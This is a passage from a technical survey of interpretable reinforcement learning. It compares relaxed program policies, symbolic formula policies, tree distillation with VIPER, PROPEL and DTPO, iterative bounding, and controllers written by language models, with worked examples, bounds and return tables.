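The position term is negligible, so the program essentially pushes in the direction the car is moving. Read literally, it applies a force of 0.92 to a car at rest at the bottom of the valley. The sigmoid gives the first branch a weight of about 0.70 in that state, which reduces the force to 0.35.

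### Programs that call neural networks

For harder robot tasks, the controllers are blends of "skills", which are neural networks that Qiu and Zhu trained beforehand. In one task, a four-legged robot starts at the bottom of a cross-shaped maze and has to reach a goal in one of the other three arms. Its skills are walking up, down, left and right. The extracted program has two conditions and three branches:

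- **Branch 1:** 95 per cent up, 5 per cent left
- **Branch 2:** 95 per cent left, 5 per cent right
- **Branch 3:** 87 per cent right, 13 per cent down

The conditions use the robot's position, the goal's position, an angle and a distance. Suppose the goal is in the right arm, six units up and six to the right, and the robot is on the center line of the maze. With the printed parameters, branch 1 has a weight of 0.79 at the start and 0.53 after the robot has moved two units up, with almost all the rest on branch 3. There, the robot's movement is 51 per cent "up" and 41 per cent "right". Hard conditions would select branch 1 until the robot had moved up about 2.2 units and branch 3 after that, so the robot would start to turn right well before it was level with the goal. The hard program could therefore behave very differently from the one Qiu and Zhu trained.

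Most of the success on these tasks depends on the skills. Over ten training runs, the maze programs ended with an average of 10 per cent of the starting distance to the goal remaining. Programs with linear controllers instead of skills had 87 per cent remaining. In a task where a two-legged running robot jumps hurdles, one successful program has no conditions. It always blends 95 per cent "forward" with 5 per cent "jump", and a reader cannot learn from it how the two networks run or jump.

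Linear controllers do better on standard locomotion benchmarks. π-PRL's programs scored 5,680 with the four-legged robot, compared with 5,786 for a neural network, and 10,773 with the running robot, compared with 14,627 for the network. These programs also keep their soft conditions.

### Settling the structure during training

If the structure weights are still spread over several programs when training ends, extraction discards programs that contributed to the return. DiPRL, the method of Hu and colleagues, pushes the weights towards a single program during training. In their grammar, as in the one above, the depth of a program determines its structure. The relaxed policy can therefore be written as

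π(a | s) = Σ_d p_d π_d(a | s),

where π_d is the program of depth d, still with sigmoid conditions, and p_d is its weight. The entropy of the structure is

H = −Σ_d p_d log p_d.

The entropy of the program weights is 0 when one program has all the weight and log D when D programs share it equally. The entropy in SAC instead measures the randomness of the actions, and SAC is designed to keep it high.

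DiPRL maximises the expected return subject to the constraint H ≤ H̄. Hu and colleagues set the limit H̄ to a tenth of the maximum, which is 0.18 for their maximum depth of 6. At that limit, the leading program has at least 95 per cent of the weight. Training turns the constraint into a penalty and maximises

J − α(H − H̄).

The coefficient α starts close to zero, rises while H is above the limit, and falls when H is below it. The structure can therefore stay mixed early on, while the agent is still learning which branches are useful.

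On DoorKey, the grid with a door and key, the chosen limit gave an average return of 0.95. A limit of zero gave 0.61, apparently because some runs settled on a poor program too early. A limit of log D, which any mixture satisfies, gave 0.19.

Hu and colleagues also tried fixed values of α. With α = 0.001, extraction lowered the DoorKey return from 0.94 to 0.70, and with α = 0.01 from 0.62 to 0.13. With α = 0.5, the DoorKey return barely fell, but returns on lunar lander were poor. With automatic tuning, the DoorKey return was 0.95 both before and after extraction. The theory predicts a smaller drop at 0.01 than at 0.001, and the opposite result probably reflects how much returns vary with only three runs per setting.

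### The bound on the discretisation gap

Hu and colleagues derive a bound on the return that extraction can cost. Suppose extraction keeps the program with the largest weight, p_max, and discards the others, whose total weight is m = 1 − p_max. As before, Q(s, a) is the relaxed policy's expected return if it takes action a first. Write Q_keep(s) for the average of Q(s, a) when the kept program chooses that first action, and Q_drop(s) for the average when the discarded programs choose it. The relaxed policy's own expected return is then

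V(s) = (1 − m) Q_keep(s) + m Q_drop(s).

The advantage of letting the kept program choose is therefore

Q_keep(s) − V(s) = m [Q_keep(s) − Q_drop(s)].

If Q_keep and Q_drop never differ by more than Δ, this advantage is at most mΔ in size. By the performance-difference identity, the difference in return is the discounted sum of these advantages over an episode. The discount factors 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

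|J(extracted) − J(relaxed)| ≤ mΔ / (1 − γ).

The entropy limits m. H is the weighted average of −log p_d, and no program has a weight above p_max, so H is at least −log p_max. It follows that p_max ≥ e^(−H), and therefore m ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H. If H is at most ε, then

|J(extracted) − J(relaxed)| ≤ Δε / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the right-hand side is Δ. This is a weak guarantee because Δ has to cover the worst state. In cart pole, the discounted return is at most 100, and one wrong push just before the pole falls can lose most of it, so Δ can be close to the whole return even when most single mistakes are harmless. At DiPRL's entropy limit of 0.18, the bound is 18Δ. The result guarantees that the loss from discarding programs approaches zero as the entropy does, but not that the loss is small at the entropies in the experiments.

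The bound also does not account for hardening the conditions, because both policies in the derivation have sigmoid conditions. The earlier soft policy for the four-cell grid, with its threshold at 0.4, shows that the bound can fail for the fully hard program. That policy is a single program with nothing to discard, so H and m are both 0 and the bound allows no loss, but hardening its condition eliminated the whole return from the bottom-left cell.

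The derivation also assumes that the relaxed policy mixes the programs' action probabilities. For continuous actions, π-PRL, whose parameterisation DiPRL reuses, instead averages the programs' outputs, as in the example with a force of 0.48. The bound does not apply directly to such a policy.

Hu and colleagues' measurements show that low entropy does not guarantee that a policy will keep its return after extraction. On the hurdles task, π-PRL's entropy had fallen to 0.4 per cent of its maximum before extraction, but the average return still dropped from 250 to −849. They attribute the drop to the hard thresholds and the randomness of the actions. DiPRL's penalty does not act on the steepness of the conditions. Policy gradient tends to sharpen soft tests, so the conditions may become steep anyway, but Hu and colleagues do not measure this.

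### Returns of π-PRL and DiPRL

The table gives average returns over three training runs, with 30 test episodes per run. The ± values are standard deviations between runs. "Extracted" is the π-PRL program immediately after conversion, and "fine-tuned" is the same program after further training. VIPER distilled its trees from the PPO networks.

| Task | PPO network | VIPER tree | π-PRL, relaxed | π-PRL, extracted | π-PRL, fine-tuned | DiPRL |
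|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, discrete | −98.6 ± 0.2 | −97.1 ± 2.1 | −172.5 ± 38.9 | −178.6 ± 30.3 | −171.8 ± 39.8 | −110.8 ± 4.1 |
| Grid with a door and key (DoorKey) | 0.97 ± 0.00 | 0.55 ± 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.32 ± 0.32 | 0.66 ± 0.39 | 0.95 ± 0.01 |
| Running robot with hurdles | −780 ± 759 | −1107 ± 928 | 250 ± 479 | −849 ± 627 | −444 ± 916 | 724 ± 52 |
| Arm pushing a puck | −87.1 ± 2.8 | −87.9 ± 2.8 | −82.4 ± 2.8 | −102.7 ± 0.7 | −80.4 ± 1.5 | −78.6 ± 1.6 |
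| Four-legged robot, maze (Ant CrossMaze) | −657 ± 65 | −997 ± 55 | 363 ± 180 | −506 ± 105 | −224 ± 226 | 220 ± 76 |

The maze shows the largest effect relative to the variation between runs. Extraction lowers π-PRL's return from 363 to −506, and fine-tuning recovers only about a third of the drop. DiPRL's return of 220 is far higher than π-PRL's after fine-tuning, though still below the relaxed policy's.

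The DoorKey comparison is less certain. Two successful runs and one almost complete failure would produce about the reported average of 0.66 and standard deviation of 0.39, so a single run may account for most of DiPRL's lead. On cart pole, π-PRL, DiPRL, VIPER and PPO all score 500. On lunar lander, PPO scores 283, DiPRL 260, the fine-tuned π-PRL program 257 and VIPER 164.

DiPRL outperforms PPO on the robot tasks, but the comparison is probably uneven. In the maze, DiPRL's robot finishes an average of 1.8 units from the goal. Qiu and Zhu's programs came that close only when they could call pretrained skills, so DiPRL's programs probably call them too, whereas the PPO network has to learn to walk from scratch.

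The large losses in the table contradict Qiu and Zhu's own report that extracted programs recover the relaxed tree's performance after fine-tuning. One difference is that Qiu and Zhu's programs keep the sigmoid conditions, while Hu and colleagues replaced them with hard thresholds. Training time may also have contributed in the maze, where Qiu and Zhu's method took about 8 million steps to converge and Hu and colleagues allowed 5 million. It cannot explain the hurdles result, because Qiu and Zhu's method needed only half a million steps there and Hu and colleagues allowed the same 5 million.

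### What the if-else chains can express

Hu and colleagues print a DiPRL program for cart pole that scores 500. With x for the cart's position and θ for the pole's angle, it reads

if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1x′ − 6.6θ − 2.3θ′ > 0 then left, else right.

The weight on the angle is 2.9 times the weight on the angular velocity, close to the ratio in the hand-written rule that pushes right when 3θ + θ′ is positive. The program also puts substantial weight on the cart's velocity, which that rule does not include.

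This program is atypically short. The final cart-pole programs had an average depth of 4.7, although one condition is enough. The entropy penalty pushes training to settle on one length but does not favor short programs. Each condition also combines all the features, so a longer program soon contains many numbers. Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, obtain programs of this kind without relaxation. They train a ReLU network with an actor-critic algorithm and translate it into if-else statements with linear conditions.

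The grammar has no loops, but Qiu and Zhu argue that repetitive behavior does not require them, because the agent reruns the program at every time step. As evidence, they trained loop-free programs to drive a car out of a parking space and to steer a simulated quadcopter past obstacles. Under test conditions that differed from training, the programs succeeded in 100 per cent of attempts with the car and 86 per cent with the quadcopter, compared with 83 and 70 per cent for neural networks.

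Loop-free programs without memory fail when the agent has to keep track of what it has already done. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Rajabpour, Aghakasiri et al., 2025) gives the example of finding the shortest path through a mostly open grid when the agent sees only the neighboring cells. A program search guided by a language model found breadth-first search, which keeps a queue of cells to explore and works on grids of any size. A fixed chain of conditions on the current observation cannot store such a queue. The comparison favored the breadth-first program by letting it jump between distant cells.

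Rajabpour and colleagues also question the common claim that programs generalise better than neural networks. They re-examined earlier comparisons in which only the programs had coped with new situations. In a set of grid puzzles, they trained a simple network on grids no larger than 12 by 12 cells, giving it only the neighbouring cells and its own last action as input. It solved four of five tasks perfectly on 100 by 100 grids, where the networks in the original study had scored 0.37 or less. In a car-racing game, networks from the original study had crashed on new tracks. When networks were trained with a reward that put less value on speed, most of those that mastered the training track also completed the new ones.

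These experiments are a reason for caution about a similar claim for π-PRL, although they did not include it. When Qiu and Zhu moved the walls and goals of the maze, their program finished with 16 per cent of the distance left, while a recurrent network that blended the same skills finished with 28 per cent left. The program's conditions use only six quantities, so part of its advantage may come from the choice of inputs.

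### Policies written as formulas

A policy for continuous actions can also be a formula, such as a = 17.17θ + 1.2θ′ for the force in cart pole. A formula without if-else tests is smooth in its constants, so gradient descent can train them directly. Only the choice of operations and variables is discrete. *Efficient Symbolic Policy Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Expression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this choice in a method called ESPL.

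ESPL starts with a neural network that has mathematical operators in place of the usual activation functions. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them to fixed operators, namely sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm, multiplication and division. Every layer receives the original state and the outputs of all earlier layers, so the network contains simple formulas alongside deeply nested ones. Each component of the action has its own network.

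Some operators need safeguards during training. For example, dividing by a number near zero would produce enormous outputs, so ESPL returns 0 when the divisor is below 0.01 and adds a penalty that pushes the divisor above that value.

ESPL leaves all the operators in the network and learns which connections to keep, instead of putting a softmax over the alternatives as π-PRL does. The weight of connection i is multiplied by a random mask that is 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise. An operator disappears from the formula when the masks remove all its outgoing connections.

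Suppose the possible terms are w₁θ, w₂θ′ and w₃ sin(5θ), with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05. The expected number of terms is the sum of the probabilities, 2.02, and most sampled formulas contain only the first two terms. ESPL obtains a short formula by penalising this sum:

L = max(Σᵢ pᵢ − l_min, 0).

The threshold l_min starts at the total number of connections and falls during training to a target between 0.2 and 1 per cent of that number. The penalty treats a connection with a weight of 17 the same as one with a weight of 0.1, so, unlike an L1 penalty, it does not shrink useful constants. When Guo and colleagues used an L1 penalty instead, the return on the bipedal walker fell from 309 to 7.

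To train the probabilities, ESPL applies the straight-through estimator to a two-option version of Gumbel-Softmax:

soft = σ((log(p / (1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀) / τ),

where g₁ and g₀ are Gumbel noise and τ is a temperature that falls during training. The mask is this value rounded to 0 or 1, and it is 1 with probability exactly p at any temperature. The network therefore always computes with a definite formula, although the formula varies from sample to sample. SAC trains the weights and probabilities together.

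By the end of training, the probabilities are on average within 0.0005 of 0 or 1, so repeated samples should give nearly the same formula. However, this average includes the discarded connections, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total, so the probabilities of the retained connections could be further from 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues do not compare returns before and after fixing the masks, but the constants need no rounding and there are no conditions to harden.

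### Returns and readability of the formulas

The table compares ESPL with a SAC network, with formulas fitted to a trained network's actions, and with π-PRL using linear controllers. It also includes deep symbolic policy (DSP), an earlier method in which a recurrent network generates formulas and learns from their returns. Length is the number of operators, constants and variables per action component.

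| Task (continuous actions) | SAC network | Fitted formula | DSP | π-PRL | ESPL | Length of ESPL formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 1000 | 212 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 | 3 |
| Mountain car | 94.7 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 95.1 | 94.0 | 6 |
| Pendulum | −155 | −1207 | −155 | −174 | −152 | 7 |
| Lunar lander | 277 | 56 | 261 | 265 | 284 | 16.5 |
| One-legged hopper | 2613 | 47 | 2122 | 2226 | 2442 | 24.6 |
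| Bipedal walker | 308 | −111 | 312 | 270 | 309 | 17 |

ESPL comes close to the neural network on every task and slightly beats it on lunar lander. It needed 500 to 3,000 episodes, while DSP needed 400,000 to 2 million. However, the ESPL scores are for the best of three runs, so a typical run may do worse. Guo and colleagues also tuned the strength of the sparsity penalty separately for each task.

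The pendulum formula shows how a product can replace an if-else test. With φ for the angle from upright, the torque before the final limit on its size is

a = −(4.27 cos φ + 0.62)(1.9 sin φ + 0.42φ′).

Near the top, cos φ is close to 1 and the first bracket is positive, so the torque opposes both the tilt and the movement. At the bottom, cos φ is −1 and the first bracket is negative, so the torque follows the movement and makes the pendulum swing higher. The change between swinging up and balancing happens a little below the horizontal.

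The formulas become much harder to read on complex tasks. For the hopper, one of the three components is a fraction with an exponential in both its numerator and its denominator, and each exponent is a product of two weighted sums. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this loss, and also note that ESPL cannot work directly from images because a formula needs a small set of meaningful variables. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) approaches visual tasks by searching for formulas over objects instead of pixels.

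## Methods that avoid relaxation, and how they compare

A tree or program can stay hard throughout training if no gradient has to pass through its tests. Distillation copies a trained network into a tree. PROPEL applies policy gradients to a network, and DTPO applies them to the tree's outputs. Iterative bounding turns each test into an action that the agent learns to take. Search methods generate whole policies and keep the ones that score well.

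### Distilling a network with VIPER

VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, copies a trained network, the teacher, into a decision tree. It repeats four steps:

1. Run a policy and record the states it visits. The first round runs the teacher, and each later round runs the latest tree.
2. Label every state with the teacher's action and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
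3. Draw a training sample from all the examples, picking each state with a probability proportional to its weight, V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).
4. Fit a tree to the sample with CART.

VIPER extends DAgger by weighting each state by how much return the worst possible action would lose, compared with V(s), the teacher's expected return from that state. In cart pole, this weight is large when the pole is about to fall and small when the pole is steady. At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in validation.

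A teacher trained by policy gradient has no Q-values, so VIPER uses the logarithms of the teacher's action probabilities instead. If the teacher gives two actions probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 in one state, that state's weight is log(0.98/0.02) = 3.9. If the probabilities in another state are 0.55 and 0.45, its weight is 0.2, so VIPER samples the first state about 19 times as often for the tree's training data.

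Bastani and colleagues use the performance-difference identity to prove a better bound than DAgger's for tasks with only a few critical states. The proof requires a convex training loss, which decision trees do not have, so the bound motivates VIPER but is not proven for it.

Weighting makes the trees much smaller. On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as features, VIPER reached the perfect score of 21 with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. In a version of cart pole, a tree with a single test was enough. On half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree scored 4,014 and the network scored 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

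Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer can verify, which is a weaker requirement than readability. For the 769-node tree, they calculated how far a given state's features could change before the action changed, which took less than 3 seconds per state. A neural network verifier took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Through verification, they also found a starting position in a simplified Pong from which a 31-node tree makes the paddle oscillate and miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree and then proved that the modified tree never loses.

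### Why the best imitator may not earn the most

In the four-cell grid, every action is optimal in the goal cell. Kohler and colleagues trained teachers with Q-learning and found that how the software breaks ties between equally good actions affects the distilled tree. When the software always chose the first action in its list, the teachers usually moved left in the goal cell. Such a teacher uses three actions: right in the left column, down in the top-right cell and left in the goal cell. A tree with one test has only two leaves, so it cannot copy all three.

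Suppose episodes last 100 steps and start in a random cell, so the teacher spends 99 per cent of its time in the goal. The table compares two trees on the states the teacher visits.

| Tree | Agreement with the teacher | Average reward over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| If x ≤ 1, right. Otherwise, left. | 99.5% | 50 |
| If x ≤ 1, right. Otherwise, down. | 1% | 99 |

The tree that imitates the teacher better never reaches the goal from the top row. The other tree is optimal, and its actions differ from the teacher's only where the choice of action doesn't matter.

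Kohler and colleagues found that VIPER returned the optimal tree less often when the software chose the first of several tied actions than when it chose among them at random. VIPER's weights should prevent this, because the goal cell has zero weight when all its actions are equally good, but Q-learning's estimates for the four actions had probably not become exactly equal.

An example from Bastani and colleagues shows a limit of VIPER's weights. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The teacher walks left and turns down just before the end, which earns the full reward. Walking right to the other end earns slightly less, and walking left to the very end earns nothing. If a policy can use only one action, "always left" agrees with the teacher in all but one of the states it visits but earns nothing, while "always right" disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. Bastani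 and colleagues use this to argue for measuring lost return instead of disagreement. However, VIPER weights each state by the return lost under the worst action, not under the one the tree takes. In nearly every state of this corridor, the worst action ends the episode with no reward, so these states all have the same weight and the weighted sample still favors "always left".

The mismatch matters most when the tree has to be small. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a three-lane road. The first lane gives 10 per cent less reward per unit of distance than the other two, which have potholes. A good teacher weaves between the potholed lanes, and a tree needs many tests to copy this. A tree with a single leaf can stay in the first lane and score about 45 of the 50 available points. With a tight depth limit, VIPER still trained the tree to copy the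 weaving, and the tree hit potholes.

In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) compute the best small tree directly for tasks with a known model, and they show that VIPER's trees are not optimal for their size. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) shrink a tree after distillation. They try small edits and run each edited policy to measure its return, so the pruning depends on reward even though the original tree came from imitation.

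### Improving a network, then projecting it onto a program

*Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) presents neurally directed program search (NDPS), which distils neural networks into programs. The user supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits which programs the search can consider. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allows if-else statements that switch between PID controllers, which set an action from the current error, its recent sum and its latest change.

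NDPS starts from a program that resembles the network. It lists programs of similar structure, fits their constants so that their actions match the network's, and keeps the closest match. It then runs this program, adds some of the situations the program encounters to the comparison set, and repeats until the reward stops rising. Verma and colleagues search for similarity to the network because reward changes too irregularly from one program to the next to guide the search. One resulting program sets the target engine-speed reading to 0.44 when the car is within 0.001 of the track's center line, and to 0.40 otherwise.

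If no program can express what the network does, the copy may be poor. PROPEL, from Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore alternates between two steps:

- **Update.** Hold the current program π fixed and train a neural correction f by policy gradient, so that the combined policy π + λf earns more. The factor λ keeps the correction small.
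- **Project.** Fit a new program to the combined policy by imitation, as in DAgger.

Each teacher starts from a program and stays close to it, so the next program is more likely to match the teacher. Projecting the teacher back onto a program can still undo an improvement that no program in the language can express.

Verma and colleagues prove that, after T rounds, the programs' average cost exceeds that of the best program by at most the order of

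σ √(1/T + ε) + β.

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias and ε the projection error. The errors of successive rounds therefore do not accumulate. The proof assumes that the expected cost is a convex function of the policy, which is generally false when actions influence later states. It also requires a convex set of programs, so Verma and colleagues allow random mixtures of programs.

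They tested PROPEL on five race tracks with 25 runs each. The table gives median lap times in seconds and, in brackets, the share of runs that crashed. The network was trained with DDPG, a policy-gradient method for continuous actions, and NDPS and VIPER were trained to imitate it.

| Track | Hand-written controller | Network | NDPS program | VIPER tree | PROPEL program | PROPEL tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
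| G-Track | 313 (0%) | 79 (24%) | 108 (24%) | 84 (24%) | 94 (4%) | 78 (4%) |
| E-Road | 323 (0%) | 90 (28%) | 127 (28%) | 88 (28%) | 119 (4%) | 79 (4%) |
| Aalborg | 244 (0%) | 101 (40%) | 163 (40%) | 111 (40%) | 147 (12%) | 110 (16%) |
| Ruudskogen | 340 (0%) | none (68%) | none (68%) | none (68%) | 125 (16%) | 119 (24%) |
| Alpine-2 | 403 (0%) | none (92%) | none (92%) | none (92%) | 257 (16%) | 236 (36%) |

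The distilled policies crashed exactly as often as the networks they copied. PROPEL crashed less often and was faster than the matching distilled policy on every track. But it had the advantage of starting from the hand-written controller in the second column, which is slow but never crashes. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from DDPG networks instead, it failed on several tracks. The experiment therefore shows that PROPEL can make an existing safe program much faster, but not that it can find one from scratch.

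### DTPO: gradients at the outputs

Vos and Verwer apply the same idea without a neural policy. Their method, decision tree policy optimisation (DTPO), starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Run the tree for 10,000 steps and estimate the advantages with a neural critic.
2. For each visited state, treat the action probabilities as free numbers and move them one gradient step in the direction that raises the expected return.
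3. Fit a new regression tree to these target probabilities, choosing all the tests afresh.
4. Keep the new tree if it improves the policy-gradient objective, and otherwise keep the old one.

Every tenth iteration, DTPO evaluates a copy in which each leaf always takes its most probable action. It returns the best of these copies.

In the one-step example, where action A is correct in states above 0.5, a hard threshold got no gradient. DTPO finds the threshold in one iteration. Both actions start with a probability of 0.5, and the advantages, scaled to unit variance, are +1 for the correct action and −1 for the wrong one. With a learning rate of 1, the target probability of A becomes 0.73 in every state above 0.5 and 0.27 in every state below. A regression tree limited to one split, fitted to these targets, splits at 0.5.

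DTPO can still get stuck in local optima, which Vos and Verwer mention as a limitation. Suppose the tree already has its threshold at 0.3, and the most likely action in each leaf has probability 0.9. After one gradient step, the average target for A is about 0.09 below 0.3, 0.81 between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.91 above 0.5. The old jump at 0.3 is much larger than the new one at 0.5, so a tree with two leaves splits at 0.3 again and the correction is lost. A third leaf would let the tree split at 0.5 as well. DTPO also needs large batches, because each new tree has to relearn the old tree's entire policy from the current batch.

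Vos and Verwer say that their algorithm, DTPO, does not alter the model class, and its design supports this. DTPO limits only the number of leaves, regrows the tree in each iteration and never differentiates a test. It converts the tree only by rounding the leaves, and it chooses the final tree by the return after rounding. Kohler and colleagues nevertheless group DTPO with soft trees and SYMPOL as a "parametric" method, meaning one that fixes the tree's shape in advance and makes the tree differentiable.

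Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, with at most 16 leaves per tree and three training runs per method. VIPER's teacher was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. The table shows nine of the tasks. Frozen lake is a slippery grid with holes.

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart pole, swinging up | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
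| Acrobot | −87 | −85 | −66 | −79 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Navigation in three dimensions | 0 | 49.3 | 0 | 53.2 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe, random opponent | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on seven. Several of DTPO's wins came on tasks where VIPER's teacher, a DQN, had failed. On cart pole, for example, the DQN scored only 306, whereas VIPER scored 500 when Hu and colleagues gave it PPO networks to copy. DTPO did poorly on the pendulum and the larger frozen lakes. A failed network can't explain its results on the pendulum and the 8 × 8 lake, because the PPO network did well on both.

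### Building the tree by actions

Topin and colleagues let the agent build its tree while it acts. In an iterative bounding MDP, the agent observes a lower and an upper bound for each feature instead of the state itself. It can take an ordinary action or compare a feature with a number, which tightens one of the bounds but incurs a small penalty. After each ordinary action, the bounds return to their widest values.

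In the top-left cell of the four-cell grid, the agent starts with only the bounds 0 to 2 for both x and y. It tests whether x ≤ 1, which narrows the bounds on x to 0 to 1, and then moves right. To extract the tree, one runs the policy on the widest bounds. If it chooses a test, that test becomes the root, and one repeats the step with the bounds that follow from each outcome. If it chooses an ordinary action, that action becomes a leaf. The policy can be a neural network during training, because the extracted tree reproduces its decisions exactly.

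The penalty favors small trees. In a crafting task, these trees matched the near-optimal returns of VIPER's trees with a depth of about 4, compared with 6 for VIPER. On cart pole, with a depth limit of 2 and episodes of 200 steps, the average returns were between 198.7 and 200.

Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce the cart-pole result. With the best settings they found, trees trained with PPO scored 139 on average and trees trained with DQN scored 53. The most common trees always chose the same action and scored about 10. A typical distilled tree scored 185. Kohler and colleagues had to guess some details, including how Topin and colleagues enforced the depth limit, so the original implementation may have worked better.

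They also explain why the method is hard to train. An agent that sees only the bounds faces a partially observable problem, and a tree corresponds to a deterministic policy with no memory of earlier observations. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even with a complete model of the environment. At the widest bounds, all four grid cells look the same, so the value of testing x there depends on how often the agent is in each cell, which depends on the policy it is still learning. An update for one observation can therefore change the correct values of all the others.

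In Kohler and colleagues' grid experiments, ordinary Q-learning found the optimal one-test tree in 3 per cent of runs. When the agent could see its cell, Q-learning found an optimal policy in 50 per cent. Giving the training targets access to the hidden state, as Topin and colleagues do, helped but did not solve the problem. As a check, Kohler and colleagues used a task in which actions do not affect the next state, which removes the partial observability. The same algorithms consistently learned the right tree on this task.

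In the grid experiments, Kohler and colleagues discount tests like any other step, whereas the original method of Topin and colleagues uses a separate discount factor close to 1 for tests. Testing therefore delays reward in the grid experiments, and the one-test tree is optimal only if the agent receives a bonus for testing. This difference does not affect the cart-pole experiments, which use no discounting.

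These results do not carry over to soft trees, SYMPOL or DTSemNet. Those trees have a fixed shape and apply their tests to the full state within a single step, so the learning algorithm never has to choose actions from bounds alone. Kohler and colleagues recommend imitation and parametric trees for future research. They also point out that iterative bounding needs only the range of each feature and an environment to train in, not a complete model of the task, as Vos and Verwer had claimed.

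### Evolution and programs written by language models

Evolutionary methods maintain a population of policies, randomly change or recombine them, and keep those with high returns. They need no derivative and can change the shape of a tree freely. In *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (Genetti et al., 2025), evolution generates the tests and Q-learning finds the best action for each leaf. *BASIL* (2025) evolves short lists of symbolic rules and maintains diversity in the population.

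Random changes to a program usually break it. Language models make changes that are more likely to be useful, because they have learned common programming patterns and often something about the task. *Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to write and revise Python policies for lunar lander. The best version of the method also gave the model information about how episodes had failed. After about 200 calls to the model and a million environment steps, this version produced a 59-line program with separate rules for high, middle and low altitudes.

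The program averaged 144 and landed successfully in 70 per cent of episodes. A PPO network averaged 214 and landed successfully in 60 per cent. The difference in success rates is weak evidence, because the search scored each program on only ten episodes. With 45 calls, the same method averaged 67, while two versions without the detailed feedback averaged 9 and 6.

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) gets better results with far less experience. For Atari games, the model receives the positions, sizes and velocities of the objects. It writes a controller and revises the code up to 20 times, each time using the results of one episode. In Pong, an early controller moved the paddle towards the ball's current height, arrived late and scored −8. The model changed the target to the ball's predicted height five steps later and made the paddle follow it more closely. The next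 episode scored +18. This controller took 7 calls and 25,312 environment steps.

The controllers beat PPO trained for 100,000 steps on all six games and PPO trained for 20 million steps on three. However, the scores are the best single episode of each run, which favours a method that tries many programs. Revisions also often made the controllers worse, with 72 per cent of episodes scoring below the best controller found so far.

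For continuous actions, Ahmed and colleagues separate a policy's structure from its numerical parameters, as π-PRL does. A language model writes a set of features, such as a clipped velocity or a sine wave for the rhythm of a gait, and random search fits the weights that turn these features into motor commands. So the language model replaces the relaxation over program structures, and random search replaces the gradient. In the game Flappy Bird, they changed the physics and refitted only the constants of an existing program, which restored full play in three of the five cases where the unchanged program had failed. Refitting did not work for reversed gravity, which required different code.

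Programs can also replace language models that choose actions themselves. *AutoHarness* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write complete policies for 16 single-player text games. The programs beat GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort on three games, tied on eight and lost on five, and they cost almost nothing per game. For multiplayer games, *PolicyEvolve* (2025) keeps a pool of earlier programs and adds a new one if it wins more than 60 per cent of its games against them.

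The low step counts do not include what the language model learned beforehand. Hand-written controllers for lunar lander and Pong are easy to find online, so the model may partly be recalling a solution. Guo, Li and colleagues acknowledge that performance could fall on tasks unlike the model's training data. But GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are much weaker programmers than the models available at the end of 2026, so the approach can probably do better now than these results show.

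### How the families compare

More groups have tried lunar lander with discrete actions than any other task. Training budgets and settings differ across studies, so the last column gives the neural network's return in the same study.

| Method | Deployed policy | Return | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, converted (Silva and colleagues) | Axis-aligned tree | −88 | 88 |
| SYMPOL (Marton and colleagues) | Axis-aligned tree | −57 | 241 |
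| VIPER (Marton and colleagues) | Axis-aligned tree | −169 | 241 |
| VIPER (Hu and colleagues) | Axis-aligned tree | 164 | 283 |
| DTSemNet (Panda and colleagues) | Oblique tree | 253 | 245 |
| DiPRL (Hu and colleagues) | Oblique if-else chain | 260 | 283 |
| Model-written code (Guo, Li and colleagues) | 59 lines of Python | 144 | 214 |

The two policies with oblique tests have the highest returns, and both were trained with gradients. Relaxation and related methods have their clearest advantage here, because VIPER and DTPO in their usual forms build trees with CART, which considers one feature at a time and so cannot produce oblique tests. The evidence for relaxation is much weaker among axis-aligned trees. VIPER's two scores differ by 333 points, and SYMPOL's score is closer than that to each of them, so tree size and implementation may matter more than the choice of method.

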